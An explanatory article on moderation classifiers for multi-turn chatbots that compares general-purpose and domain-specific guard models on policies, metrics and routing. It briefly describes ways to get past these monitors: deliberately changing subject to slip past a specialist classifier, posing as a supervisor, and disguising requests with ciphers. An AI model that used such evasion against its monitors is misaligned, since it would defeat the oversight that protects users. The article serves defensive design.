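# Domain-specific and general-purpose classifiers for moderating multi-turn conversations with language models

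## What does a moderation classifier do in a conversation?

A moderation classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a program that checks whether messages to or from a language model break a safety policy. Most current classifiers are themselves language models, usually far smaller than the model they check. General-purpose classifiers use a broad list of harms and cover conversations on any subject, while domain-specific ones cover a single field, such as mental health, finance or law. A company with a chatbot in one of those fields can use either kind or both. One proposal is to have a general-purpose classifier read the first turn and a domain-specific one read the rest. How well this works depends on what each classifier reads, what label it returns and how its mistakes add up over a long conversation.

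### The path of one message

Suppose someone has written eight messages to a counselling chatbot about a failing marriage, and the ninth reads "I want to end it". A classifier first checks that message, in what is called the input check. If the message passes, the chat model's reply goes through an output check. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, documents this sequence for its moderation service, Bedrock Guardrails. When a message fails the input check, the service sends back a fixed notice and discards whatever the model has generated. When a reply fails the output check, the service replaces it with a notice or masks the sensitive details in it. A reply that passes reaches the user unchanged.

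Users mostly ask for things and models mostly supply them, so Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, treat moderating requests and moderating replies as separate tasks, and say they are the first to do so. A request and its reply can differ in safety, as when a model refuses a harmful request or gives a dangerous answer to an innocuous one. An output classifier that also reads the request may wrongly flag a safe reply because of what the user asked. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore proposes a guard model design that separates the text being judged from the text that only supplies context. Operators also differ in how much they rely on the output check. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, found that public test sets disagree more about prompts than about replies. They suspect that some test sets label borderline prompts safe on the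 expectation that the model will answer safely, while others label them unsafe.

The operator chooses what happens after a classifier flags content. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, a flag in ChatGPT usually leads to a warning or a blocked reply, and in rare cases to an account ban. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a mode that only records the flag, which lets an operator test a classifier before relying on it.

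A flag can also change the reply. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier they built for mental health support at the company Sword Health. In their tests, each flag sent the chat model an instruction to make a safety intervention, such as offering crisis resources. They argue that a coding assistant can safely refuse to write malware, but a chatbot that breaks off a conversation with a distressed user may cause harm. Finally, the operator can send the conversation to a human reviewer. Al-Sibai, reporting for the news site Futurism, quotes OpenAI's statement that it routes users who are planning to harm others to a small team of reviewers with the authority to ban accounts. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI adds that it notifies law enforcement when the risk to others is imminent and credible. A false flag may therefore only make a reply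 slightly stilted, or it may lead a stranger to read the conversation.

### What the classifier reads and what it labels

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply, and a classifier may read either part. The history is every turn before the message under judgement. Farinhas and colleagues define the input check as a prediction from the history and the current message, which one can write as

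yₜ = f(hₜ, mₜ)

where mₜ is the user's message at turn t, hₜ is the history, and yₜ is a label from a fixed set: in their case safe, self-harm or harm to others. For an output check the function takes the reply as well, so that yₜ = f(hₜ, mₜ, rₜ). Not every definition has room for history. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) one prompt and one response go in, a label for each comes out, and no separate term stands for what came before.

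Even when the formula includes the conversation history, the classifier receives only the part that the operator passes to it, called the input window. This window may hold the current message alone, the last few turns or everything so far, up to a limit. Inan et al. and Farinhas et al. both trained their models on sequences of at most 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and a long session may exceed that length.

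A classifier's verdict can depend on how much of the conversation it reads. For example, a user might write eight messages about their marriage and then write "I want to end it" in the ninth. Farinhas and colleagues list those words among their examples of suicidal ideation, so it is reasonable for a classifier that reads only the ninth message to flag it. The earlier messages make divorce the more likely meaning, though a careful counsellor would still ask what the user meant.

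A label can belong to a turn or to a whole conversation. In the scheme of Farinhas and colleagues the turn label records whether the current message brings in a risk that changes how the system should respond. If a user discloses a suicide plan at turn 5 and asks an ordinary question about sleep at turn 6, turn 6 may count as safe while the conversation plainly does not. The simplest conversation label marks the whole as unsafe when at least one turn is unsafe. (It misses a harmful request that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces.)

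Harm can be rare or fairly common in the same data, depending on whether the unit is a turn or a conversation. The test set of Farinhas and colleagues has 67 conversations with 1,134 user messages, about 17 per conversation. Psychologists playing patients wrote the messages, and three other psychologists labelled each one. They marked 3.7% of the turns (about 42) as unsafe, but 25.4% of the conversations (about 17) contain at least one unsafe turn.

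### Three kinds of classifier

A general-purpose classifier learns a broad list of harms from examples on all sorts of subjects. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a current example. Zhao and colleagues trained it on more than 1.19 million samples, some with human labels and some synthetic, of which about 41% were prompts and 59% responses. Its list has nine entries:

- violence
- non-violent crime
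- sexual content
- personal information
- suicide and self-harm
- unethical acts
- politically sensitive falsehoods
- copyright violation
- jailbreaks, meaning attempts to override the model's instructions (for user messages only)

The classifier receives the policy and the conversation, but its template limits it to labeling the last user message or the last reply. Earlier turns serve only as context.

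Qwen3Guard returns a severity level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. For a reply, it also indicates whether the chat model refused. The controversial level is for content on which reasonable policies differ. To find such content, Zhao and colleagues trained a strict and a lenient model on different mixtures of safe and unsafe samples, ran both on data that neither had seen, and labeled the cases where the two disagreed as controversial. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

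A second version, Stream Qwen3Guard, scores the reply token by token as the chat model writes it, and flags the reply when it judges two tokens in a row to be harmful. In a test on 813 replies in which people had marked the first harmful sentence, its first flag fell within that sentence in nearly 86% of them. It is about two points less accurate on average than the version that reads the finished reply.

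The first Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was an early model of this type. Inan and colleagues trained and tested it on 13,997 prompts with their responses, using six categories of harm. Only 89 of the prompts fell under suicide and self-harm. The model outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Its template accepts multi-turn conversations, but its training data contained only single exchanges. The team took only the opening message of each conversation in an older dataset and had a Llama model write one response to it.

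A domain-specific classifier covers fewer harms than a general-purpose one, and its training data is more concentrated on them. MindGuard covers two, self-harm and harm to others. Its third label, safe, includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma and figures of speech such as drowning in work. Real crises are too rare to supply enough examples, so Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios with clinical experts and had one language model play the patient and another the therapist. The model that had played the patient then labelled every user message. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 21.3% of them labelled self-harm, which the team used to train an existing classifier, Qwen3Guard, further. The labelling model had access to the whole conversation, but MindGuard has only the messages so far, so some of its training labels may rest on information that it will lack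 in use.

A flexible-policy classifier applies a written policy supplied at the time of use. For example, gpt-oss-safeguard, described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it the same day. An ordinary classifier learns a policy only indirectly, from thousands of examples that people labelled under it, so changing the policy requires retraining. OpenAI concedes that its model is slow and expensive to run on all content, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better.

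Guard models need training to read a policy. According to *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a flexible-policy model, a guard model with fixed labels tends to learn to judge content by surface patterns and may keep doing so when its prompt contains a new policy. The remedy is to train the model on the same content under several policies, with the correct label worked out separately for each. Inan and colleagues had already used a simple form of this, deleting the violated category from the list of harms in some training examples and changing the label to safe.

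The boundaries between the kinds of classifier are loose. Farinhas and colleagues count Llama Guard as a flexible-policy model because an operator can swap its list of harms, but they note that its training data came from a general list. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a model with 28 built-in categories to which operators can add their own, and the platform in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets operators choose the active categories and the sensitivity for each call. Anyone who compares a "general" classifier with a specialist has to state which policy the general one used.

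### Counting the mistakes

Recall is the share of harmful messages that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In an invented example of how these measures interact, 40 of 1,000 turns are harmful, roughly the proportion in the MindGuard test set, and the classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

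| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful turns | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless turns | 48 | 912 | 960 |

Precision is 36 out of 84, or 43%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless turn in twenty, because harmless turns far outnumber harmful ones. If 400 of the 1,000 turns had been harmful, the same classifier would have produced 360 correct flags and 30 false ones, a precision of 92%. An operator can therefore learn little from a test set full of harmful cases about precision in a service where they are rare.

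F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is low whenever either of them is low. In the example it is 0.58, and with 400 harmful turns it would be 0.91. F1 also depends on the policy used to label the test set. On ToxicChat, a permissively labelled set of real user messages, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 68.9 (out of 100) for their largest model in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, the model scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 against 76.0 in loose mode. Their reported average of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever mode did better on each test set. With one mode fixed, the same figures average about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of an older rival, PolyGuard. An operator who knows its own policy can pick the right mode, but the gap between 86 and 90 comes entirely from choosing the mode for each test set,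 not from more accurate detection.

A classifier normally bases its verdict on a score, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe", and the operator sets the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. AUROC measures the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it does not depend on how common harm is. Farinhas and colleagues report AUROC but leave out precision and F1 because, they argue, these hold only for a particular threshold. They also report the false positive rate at the thresholds where recall reaches 90% and 95%. These rates are probably more useful to an operator, since AUROC also gives weight to thresholds at which the classifier would flag half of all harmless messages.

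All of these measures count single turns, but errors accumulate over a conversation. If a classifier has a false positive rate of 2% per turn and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless 17-turn conversation is 1 − 0.98¹⁷, or 29%. Reducing that chance to 2% would require a per-turn rate of about 0.12%. The 2% rate is not a pessimistic assumption, since the best model of Farinhas and colleagues wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless messages at 90% recall. The same calculation with that rate gives a 41% chance of a false flag.

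Errors within a conversation are probably not independent. A user who talks in dark metaphors will repeatedly trigger the same classifier, so false flags are concentrated in fewer conversations. The true figure in the invented case would then be between 2% and 29%. Detection is also more likely when a conversation has several harmful turns. At 90% recall, again assuming independent errors, a conversation with two harmful turns has a 99% chance of at least one correct flag. But if the classifier flags only the second, the chat model has already answered the first.

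## Why would the first turn go to a general model and later turns to a domain-specific one?

Under this rule, the general-purpose classifier reads the user's message and the model's reply at turn 1, and the domain-specific classifier reads them at every later turn. The rule does not specify how much of the conversation each classifier receives, so this section assumes that both receive the whole conversation so far and differ only in their training.

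No published system or experiment appears to use this rule. The closest is the router in *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which picks a chat model to answer each turn. It uses only the user's query at turn 1, and also uses a stored summary of the conversation from turn 2. But it chooses from the same chat models at every turn. These differ mainly in size and price rather than subject, and none of them moderates anything. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a moderation router that predicts which of six safety domains a conversation falls under and picks specialised classifiers accordingly, regardless of the turn. The case for the rule therefore rests on argument and on studies run for other purposes.

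### Five turns with a pharmacy assistant

Suppose a pharmacy's website has a chatbot with two classifiers, a general one and a pharmacy one that covers drug misuse, dangerous doses and combinations, and prescription fraud. A user sends the chatbot five messages.

| Turn | User's message | What the general classifier has to go on | What the pharmacy classifier has to go on | Reads it under the rule |
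|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Hi, a question about my mum's tablets" | Nothing on its list of harms | Medicines, but no drug named | General |
| 2 | "She's on warfarin" | The name of a drug | A blood thinner with little margin for error | Pharmacy |
| 3 | "And ibuprofen?" | A question about a common painkiller | Two drugs that together raise the risk of bleeding | Pharmacy |
| 4 | "How many before she'd notice?" | Perhaps a plan to harm someone | Perhaps a covert overdose of a risky drug | Pharmacy |
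| 5 | "Write my sister a text that scares her off visiting" | Intimidation | Nothing on its list of harms | Pharmacy |

At turn 3 the user's question is harmless, but the reply could be dangerous. If the chat model says the two drugs go well together, the pharmacy classifier is more likely than the general one to flag the reply. On its own, the fourth message could be about something harmless, but after the first three it comes from either a worried carer or someone who means to drug a parent. Both classifiers can detect the possible danger because both have the history. The rule fails at turn 5 because the general classifier, which would probably have flagged the message, was used only at turn 1.

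### Anything can come first

The first turn would go to a general classifier because an opening message has no history and could be about anything, so covering many harms matters more than knowing one field deeply. Some evidence suggests that openings need this broad coverage. In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) analysed about 295,000 English conversations from a public website that offered lightly moderated models in 2023. Toxicity was often high at the start, because users asked for toxic content outright, and lower later on, partly because users gave up when the model refused. Some of the fall may come from the scoring, which was done with OpenAI's moderation tool, since a follow-up such as "Tell me more" can ask for the same content in clean words.

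A pharmacy, however, knows its chatbot's purpose before the first message arrives. Farinhas and colleagues also knew the purpose of their counselling service in advance, and they apply MindGuard to every user message, including the first. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a classifier for companion chatbots whose training data also covers first replies. Each unsafe conversation normally supplies two training examples, one ending with the first unsafe reply and labelled unsafe, and one ending a reply earlier and labelled safe. When the chatbot's very first reply is unsafe, there is no earlier reply to end on, so the conversation supplies only the unsafe example. Evidently some companion conversations become unsafe at the first turn, in ways that a companion-specific list of harms covers.

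The first turn can also contain technical language. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value a lender assigns to an asset, and a user may open by asking how to keep one out of a report to investors. A classifier that interprets the word in its everyday sense is unlikely to flag the question.

Many conversations also end before the rule brings in the specialist. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) extracted about 11,000 health conversations from two public collections of real chats, WildChat (logs from ChatGPT) and LMSYS-Chat-1M (the source that Schneider and colleagues used). Of these, 55% had a single turn and another 18% had two. The 11,000 conversations contain about 25,000 user messages, so roughly 44% of the messages are openings, which the rule would not send to a health classifier. People may well stay longer in a health app than on a general chatbot,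 which would lower that share. But the rule would still keep the health classifier from checking any opening message, even though most openings in a health app are about health.

### What the first exchange reveals

An operator cannot always tell from the first message what a conversation is about, although the argument for switching classifiers at turn 2 assumes it can. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which sorts the user messages in WildChat by type, gives the example of a user who opens with "hi" and then asks for a long poem about AI. Under this rule, the general classifier would check the greeting and the domain-specific one would check the first real request.

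Even when the subject is clear, the facts that make a question risky may come later. Paruchuri and colleagues point out that patients generally leave details out of their first message, partly because they do not know which ones matter. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), which reports four studies with 163 participants, supports this. It found that an assistant could draw out details people would not have volunteered by asking questions, and that participants valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. In the pharmacy conversation, the user mentions warfarin only at turn 2, and without it the question about ibuprofen would be unremarkable. Such delays have little effect on how well the rule works, because the pharmacy classifier is already in use by the time the details appear.

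A more serious difficulty is that this arrangement requires the domain to be uncertain at turn 1 and settled by turn 2. In a single-purpose service, the operator knows the domain in advance. In an all-purpose chatbot, the domain is open at turn 1, but the operator needs a set of domain-specific classifiers and a way to choose among them by subject rather than by turn number. The two assumptions are most plausible together for a single-purpose service that strangers also use for other things, such as a free chatbot on a shop's website.

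### Short messages that depend on earlier ones

The rule also assumes that later messages are shorter, more technical and harder to interpret alone than opening messages. The evidence on length is mixed. Schneider and colleagues found that prompts became shorter and simpler after the first, and they suggest that people take more care over the opening. *Prompt Programming* (2025), a study of students who solved programming problems by instructing a language model, found a similar pattern, especially in the last set of problems, where the opening had to describe a complicated task. But in *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected conversations from 1,058 paid participants and found that the median user message was 13 tokens long and that length stayed roughly stable from turn to turn. Those participants asked mostly about everyday matters such as travel, food and business. A pharmacy's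 customers are probably more like them than like programming students, so their opening messages may be as short as their later ones.

None of these studies counts technical terms by turn. Schneider and colleagues measured simplicity with a reading-ease score, which falls as words and sentences get longer. Drug names and legal terms tend to be long, so a marked shift towards technical language should have lowered the score, but it rose. This is weak evidence against such a shift, since shorter sentences alone can raise the score and most of the conversations were not about a specialised field.

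There is better evidence that later messages depend on earlier ones. Xue and colleagues used a model to score other models' answers from 1 to 10, and counted a message as context-dependent if removing all the earlier turns lowered the score by at least three points. They tested only conversations with more than one turn, and found that 58.7% of the tested turns from WildChat and 54.2% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M were context-dependent. A message that a chat model cannot answer well without the earlier turns is probably also hard to moderate without them, though Xue and colleagues did not test moderation.

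But this is a reason to let a classifier read the conversation history, not to switch classifiers. Mistral, a French AI company, offers a general moderation model trained to classify the last turn of a conversation in light of the earlier ones, and Qwen3Guard also takes earlier turns as context. A pharmacy classifier trained only on single messages might label "How many before she'd notice?" no more accurately than a general one.

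### What the specialist adds

If both classifiers can read the history, any advantage of the domain-specific one has to come from its knowledge of the field's language and rules. *SafeMT* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, argues that the safety rules for health, financial and legal advice differ markedly from those for other subjects. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that 19 classifiers had different strengths across eight domains, and MindGuard raised fewer false alarms than general classifiers at the same recall. But different rules don't necessarily require different classifiers, and *SafeMT* itself proposes one small model for all subjects, which infers the user's intent and the setting from the dialogue and writes suitable safety rules for the chat model to follow.

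This advantage applies from the first turn. A classifier that recognises warfarin as a risky drug in the third message will also recognise it in the first. If the pharmacy classifier is better on questions about medicines, it is also better when a conversation opens with one, yet the rule sends that opening to the general model. The advantage is also limited to the harms the classifier was trained on. MindGuard has no label for malware or fraud, and the pharmacy classifier has none for intimidation.

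### Leaving the domain

That limit matters less if the conversation stays within the domain. Jin and colleagues classified each user message by its relation to what came before. Of these messages, 57.0% extended or built on the previous task, 12.5% were completely new requests and 25.2% opened a conversation. Excluding the openings, about one message in six was a completely new request.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives a much higher figure for WildChat. New requests made up 40.4% of user messages in conversations with several turns, or 55% of those after the opening message. But a second translation request on the same theme as the first can count as new, so the share that changes the subject must be well below 55%. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the collection, reports that users frequently change topic. In one of its examples, a user asks whether it is wrong to feel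 depressed and then asks for PHP code, which a mental health classifier would by then be moderating. Schneider and colleagues, however, put the share of conversations with several topics below 5%, apparently from reading a sample they had picked for its toxicity.

These figures differ largely because they use different definitions of a new subject, and all of them come from people using a general-purpose chatbot. Customers on a pharmacy's website would presumably change the subject less often. We can't tell how much less from Paruchuri and colleagues' health conversations, because the team excluded any conversation in which more than half of the messages were off-topic.

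An innocent change of subject does little damage, since a request for PHP code is harmless whichever classifier reads it. Users who leave the domain on purpose are more worrying, because the rule is easy to exploit. Someone who begins with a question about cough syrup only has to get past a classifier for medicines from the second message on. Parloa's *Inside Conversation Defense*, a customer-service company's account of its own product, describes attackers who changed approach mid-conversation, posing as supervisors or quality assessors to skip verification. On every request, Parloa runs a generic harm filter, custom filters and a guard that reads the whole conversation, so later messages still go through the generic filter.

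An operator with a narrow service can also defend it by refusing anything off topic. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes training data that teaches a classifier to judge whether each turn in a dialogue keeps to the topics the chatbot is allowed to discuss. Adding these dialogues to ordinary safety data raised the average score on two tests of custom policies from 0.871 to 0.893 with one set of safety data, and from 0.861 to 0.872 with another. The gains are small, and the tests measured how well a classifier follows custom policies in general, not how well it detects a change of subject. But a topic check could stop the message to the sister at turn 5 even if no classifier recognised it as intimidation.

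### When the switch pays

The choice between the two classifiers at any turn depends largely on p, the share of harmful messages at that turn that belong to the domain. If the classifiers have equal false positive rates and all misses are equally bad, the better choice is the one with the higher recall over all the harmful messages at that turn.

Take some invented figures. The pharmacy classifier has a recall of 90% on harmful messages in its domain and 30% on the rest, and the general classifier has 70% and 80%. Their overall recall is then

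pharmacy: 0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

general: 0.7p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.1p

The pharmacy classifier does better when 0.3 + 0.6p is greater than 0.8 − 0.1p, which happens when p is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

| p (invented) | Recall of the pharmacy classifier | Recall of the general classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 84% | 71% |

Switching to the pharmacy classifier raises the number of misses per 100 harmful messages from 25 to 40 at p = 0.5, but lowers it from 29 to 16 at p = 0.9.

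The same reasoning works for any pair of classifiers. If the specialist gains g in recall inside its domain and loses l outside it, the threshold is l/(g + l). The threshold is high here because the loss (l = 0.5) is much larger than the gain (g = 0.2). If the pharmacy classifier caught 60% of the harm outside its domain instead of 30%, the threshold would fall to 0.5. A pharmacy may also reasonably consider a missed overdose worse than a missed insult. If a miss inside the domain is k times as bad as one outside, the threshold becomes l/(kg + l), which is 0.56 with k = 2 and the original figures.

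The share of harmful messages that are on the subject, p, can be very different from the share of all messages that are on the subject. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 9,500 out of 10,000 later messages to the pharmacy are about medicines and 19 of those are harmful. Of the other 500, 20 are harmful, since people who use a pharmacy's chatbot for something else more often have bad intentions. Then 95% of the messages are on the subject, but p is only 19/39, or 0.49, and the general classifier is still the better choice. Figures on how often users change the subject are therefore not enough to choose between the classifiers, and none of the studies above measures p at any turn. Nor can p be estimated from the MindGuard test set, which has no labels for harm outside its domain, so p is 1 by construction.

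The rule is right if p is below the threshold at turn 1 and above it at every later turn. In a counselling service, p may well be above the threshold from the start, in which case the domain-specific classifier should handle the first turn too. Where p stays below the threshold, the general classifier should handle every turn. On these assumptions, the turn number matters only as a proxy for p, which an operator could estimate directly from a sample of its own labelled conversations.

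The turn number is only a rough guide to a message's subject, because conversations at the same turn can be about different things. Suppose half the harmful messages at turn 5 are about medicines and half are not. The general classifier catches 75% of them and the pharmacy classifier 60%. An operator who sent each message to the classifier suited to its subject would catch 85%. Any real sorting would make mistakes and catch fewer. But the text of a message often shows its subject, as with the threat to the sister, which doesn't mention medicine.

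## When does a domain-specific classifier do better than a general one?

The pharmacy example used made-up recall figures for harmful messages about medicines, 90% for the domain-specific classifier and 70% for the general one. Researchers have measured real advantages for domain-specific classifiers in mental health, finance, medicine, law and companion chatbots, mostly by testing their own classifiers on datasets they built.

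In a specialised field, a general classifier can miss harm expressed in technical terms. It can also flag harmless messages because the field deals with painful subjects. For example, a patient who tells a therapist about a violent father uses many of the same words as someone planning an assault. Testing for both failures requires harmful requests full of jargon as well as harmless messages that sound alarming.

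### Harm in technical language

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) focused on harm that classifiers miss. They built a classifier, ExpGuard, for finance, medicine and law. One of their examples, from finance, is a request for ways to obscure high haircuts in asset valuations.

To produce such requests, the team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write harmful prompts around each one. Three models from other developers labelled every sample, and the team kept only those that at least two models put in the same category. The training set has 56,653 samples, of which about 35% come from the three fields and the rest from general sources. The test set has 2,275 samples, each a single prompt or a prompt with one reply, so it contains no later turns.

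The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for ExpGuard and some competing classifiers. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and Aegis-Guard from NVIDIA.

| Classifier | Finance prompts | Medical prompts | Legal prompts | All prompts | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 84.8 | 77.7 | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.2 |
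| Llama Guard 3 8B | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Azure (Microsoft) | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Choi and colleagues report that ExpGuard outscores WildGuard by 8.9 points on prompts and 15.3 on replies. WildGuard is the best general classifier on prompts, but Aegis-Guard does better on replies, where ExpGuard leads it by 5.5 points.

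The team also retrained ExpGuard without the samples from the three fields. Its score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's, so the domain data accounts for nearly all of its lead there. Its score on replies fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, so its advantage there must come almost entirely from something else, such as its general training data. Knowing the jargon may matter less for replies because a reply that goes along with a harmful request often states the harm explicitly.

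Some of the labels are debatable. One prompt that the team presents as harmful asks how to do arbitrage betting, which means placing bets with several bookmakers whose odds together guarantee a profit. The team acknowledges in its explanation that this is not always illegal, though many platforms forbid it. A general classifier that lets such a prompt through is arguably right, but this counts as a miss if the prompt is labelled harmful. Experts checked only the finance part of the test set, not the medical and legal parts. These experts were members of the team with banking experience, and they agreed closely with the models' labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for replies).

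Another experiment gives some support to the idea that general classifiers miss the meaning of technical requests. The team disguised harmful prompts with several jailbreak methods, such as putting the text into a cipher. Llama Guard 3 and the Aegis-Guard models flagged some of the disguised requests more often than the plain ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that these models failed to recognise the harm in the original wording and detected only the odd form of the attack. ExpGuard was only marginally better than WildGuard at detecting disguised requests in the three fields until the team added 270 disguised examples to its training data.

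The language-model classifiers in the comparison all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not show how far ExpGuard would lead a newer general model such as Qwen3Guard.

### Which general classifier?

How much better a domain-specific classifier does depends on which general classifier it is compared with, and the best general classifier varies by domain. *Poly-Guard*, a test dataset also called GuardSet-X, contains more than 100,000 examples across eight domains. Its developers extracted over 1,000 rules from official documents, such as bar association guidance and social platforms' conduct rules. For each rule, they had a language model write examples that break it, then safe examples on the same topic. They tested 19 classifiers, all general-purpose, so their results cannot show how a domain-specific classifier would compare.

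These are the F1 scores of five of the classifiers in some of the domains. LLM Guard is GPT-4o used as a classifier, Granite Guardian comes from IBM, and MDJudge 2 from OpenSafetyLab.

| Classifier | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
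| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 76.9 | 65.6 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 49.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |

LLM Guard ranks first of the 19 classifiers on messaging platforms (including Instagram and X) and eighth in code generation. Llama Guard 2 ranks second in cybersecurity but only tenth in messaging. The newer Llama Guard 3 8B does better than Llama Guard 2 in messaging but much worse in finance, law and code.

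The policy behind the test labels also affects the ranking. WildGuard's finance scores are similar on *Poly-Guard* (86.5) and ExpGuard's prompts (84.8). But the defensive version of Aegis-Guard scores 85.7 on ExpGuard's legal prompts and 52.1 on law in *Poly-Guard*. ExpGuard's legal requests are built around terms from Wikipedia, while *Poly-Guard*'s legal set contains violations of professional rules. A law firm that relied on either score to pick a classifier could choose badly.

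Most of the classifiers' errors in *Poly-Guard* are failures to flag harmful content. On social media, for instance, their average precision is 70% and their average recall is 48%, even though the harmless examples cover the same topics as the harmful ones. The tests that focus most on false flags come from mental health.

### Painful subjects in therapy

MindGuard's three classes (safe, self-harm and harm to others) follow the way clinicians respond to risk. A threat to an identifiable person, or signs that someone is abusing a child, can legally require a therapist to protect or report. Self-harm calls for a risk assessment and a safety plan made with the patient. General lists of harms usually put threats, abuse and other violence under one heading. There is also no reason for them to separate out painful but harmless messages, but Farinhas and colleagues included many of these in their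 training data. The safe class makes up 62.1% of the training messages and includes messages from people who have thoughts of not wanting to live but also have strong reasons to stay alive.

Each synthetic training dialogue follows a plan. In one plan, a lonely person greets the therapist and talks about isolation in turns 1 to 5, wonders in turns 6 and 7 whether anyone would notice if they disappeared, and says in turn 8 that they want to kill themselves. In other plans, the risk stays ambiguous throughout or the person calms down. These dialogues teach the classifier what ordinary distress and a crisis look like, and where one becomes the other.

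The test set is much closer to real therapy. Ten psychologists each held several 25-minute conversations with a chat model, playing seven types of patient, such as an anxious marketing coordinator and an electrician who avoids talking about feelings. The three psychologists who labelled the messages read the conversation up to and including the message they were rating, and saw the chat model's reply only after giving their rating.

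Farinhas and colleagues ran MindGuard and the general classifiers on the 1,134 user messages. Some of the general classifiers received the three classes in their prompt, while the others used their own lists of harms. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters. The PolyGuard classifier is unrelated to the test data with almost the same name.

| Classifier | Policy | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
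|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | Learned in training | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | Learned in training | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Three classes in prompt | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Three classes in prompt | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Three classes in prompt | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Three classes in prompt | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |
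| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Own list | 0.953 | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | Own list | 0.946 | 16.4% | 24.7% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Own list | 0.934 | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | Own list | 0.921 | 21.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Own list | 0.913 | 23.8% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | Own list | 0.889 | 40.1% | 56.9% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | Own list | 0.839 | 50.8% | 53.5% |

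At 90% recall, MindGuard 8B would raise about one false flag in every two conversations of this length. Llama Guard 3 8B would raise about one per conversation, and Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode between two and three.

The comparison with Qwen3Guard shows most clearly what domain training adds, because MindGuard is Qwen3Guard with further training. At 8B parameters, that training cut the false positive rate from 15.0% to 3.1%. Part of the improvement comes from a change in what should be flagged. If Qwen3Guard flags a patient's account of a past assault as violent content, it may be applying its own categories correctly, but the flag is an error under the psychologists' labels. Llama Guard 3 8B, which had the psychologists' definitions in its prompt, came much closer to MindGuard, so a general classifier is harder to beat when it is given the domain's rules.

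The scoring method may partly explain the very poor result for gpt-oss-safeguard 20B. Farinhas and colleagues used the probability each model gave to the word "unsafe" when writing its label. A model that reasons first has usually reached a verdict by then, so its probabilities may be close to 0 or 1 and rank borderline messages poorly. However, the 120B version also reasons first, and it did far better.

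All of these figures are based on about 42 unsafe messages, so a few unusual ones can change a model's result considerably. A classifier has to catch 38 of them to reach 90% recall and 40 to reach 95%. For Qwen3Guard 8B in loose mode, catching the two extra messages raises the false positive rate from 23.8% to 53.5%.

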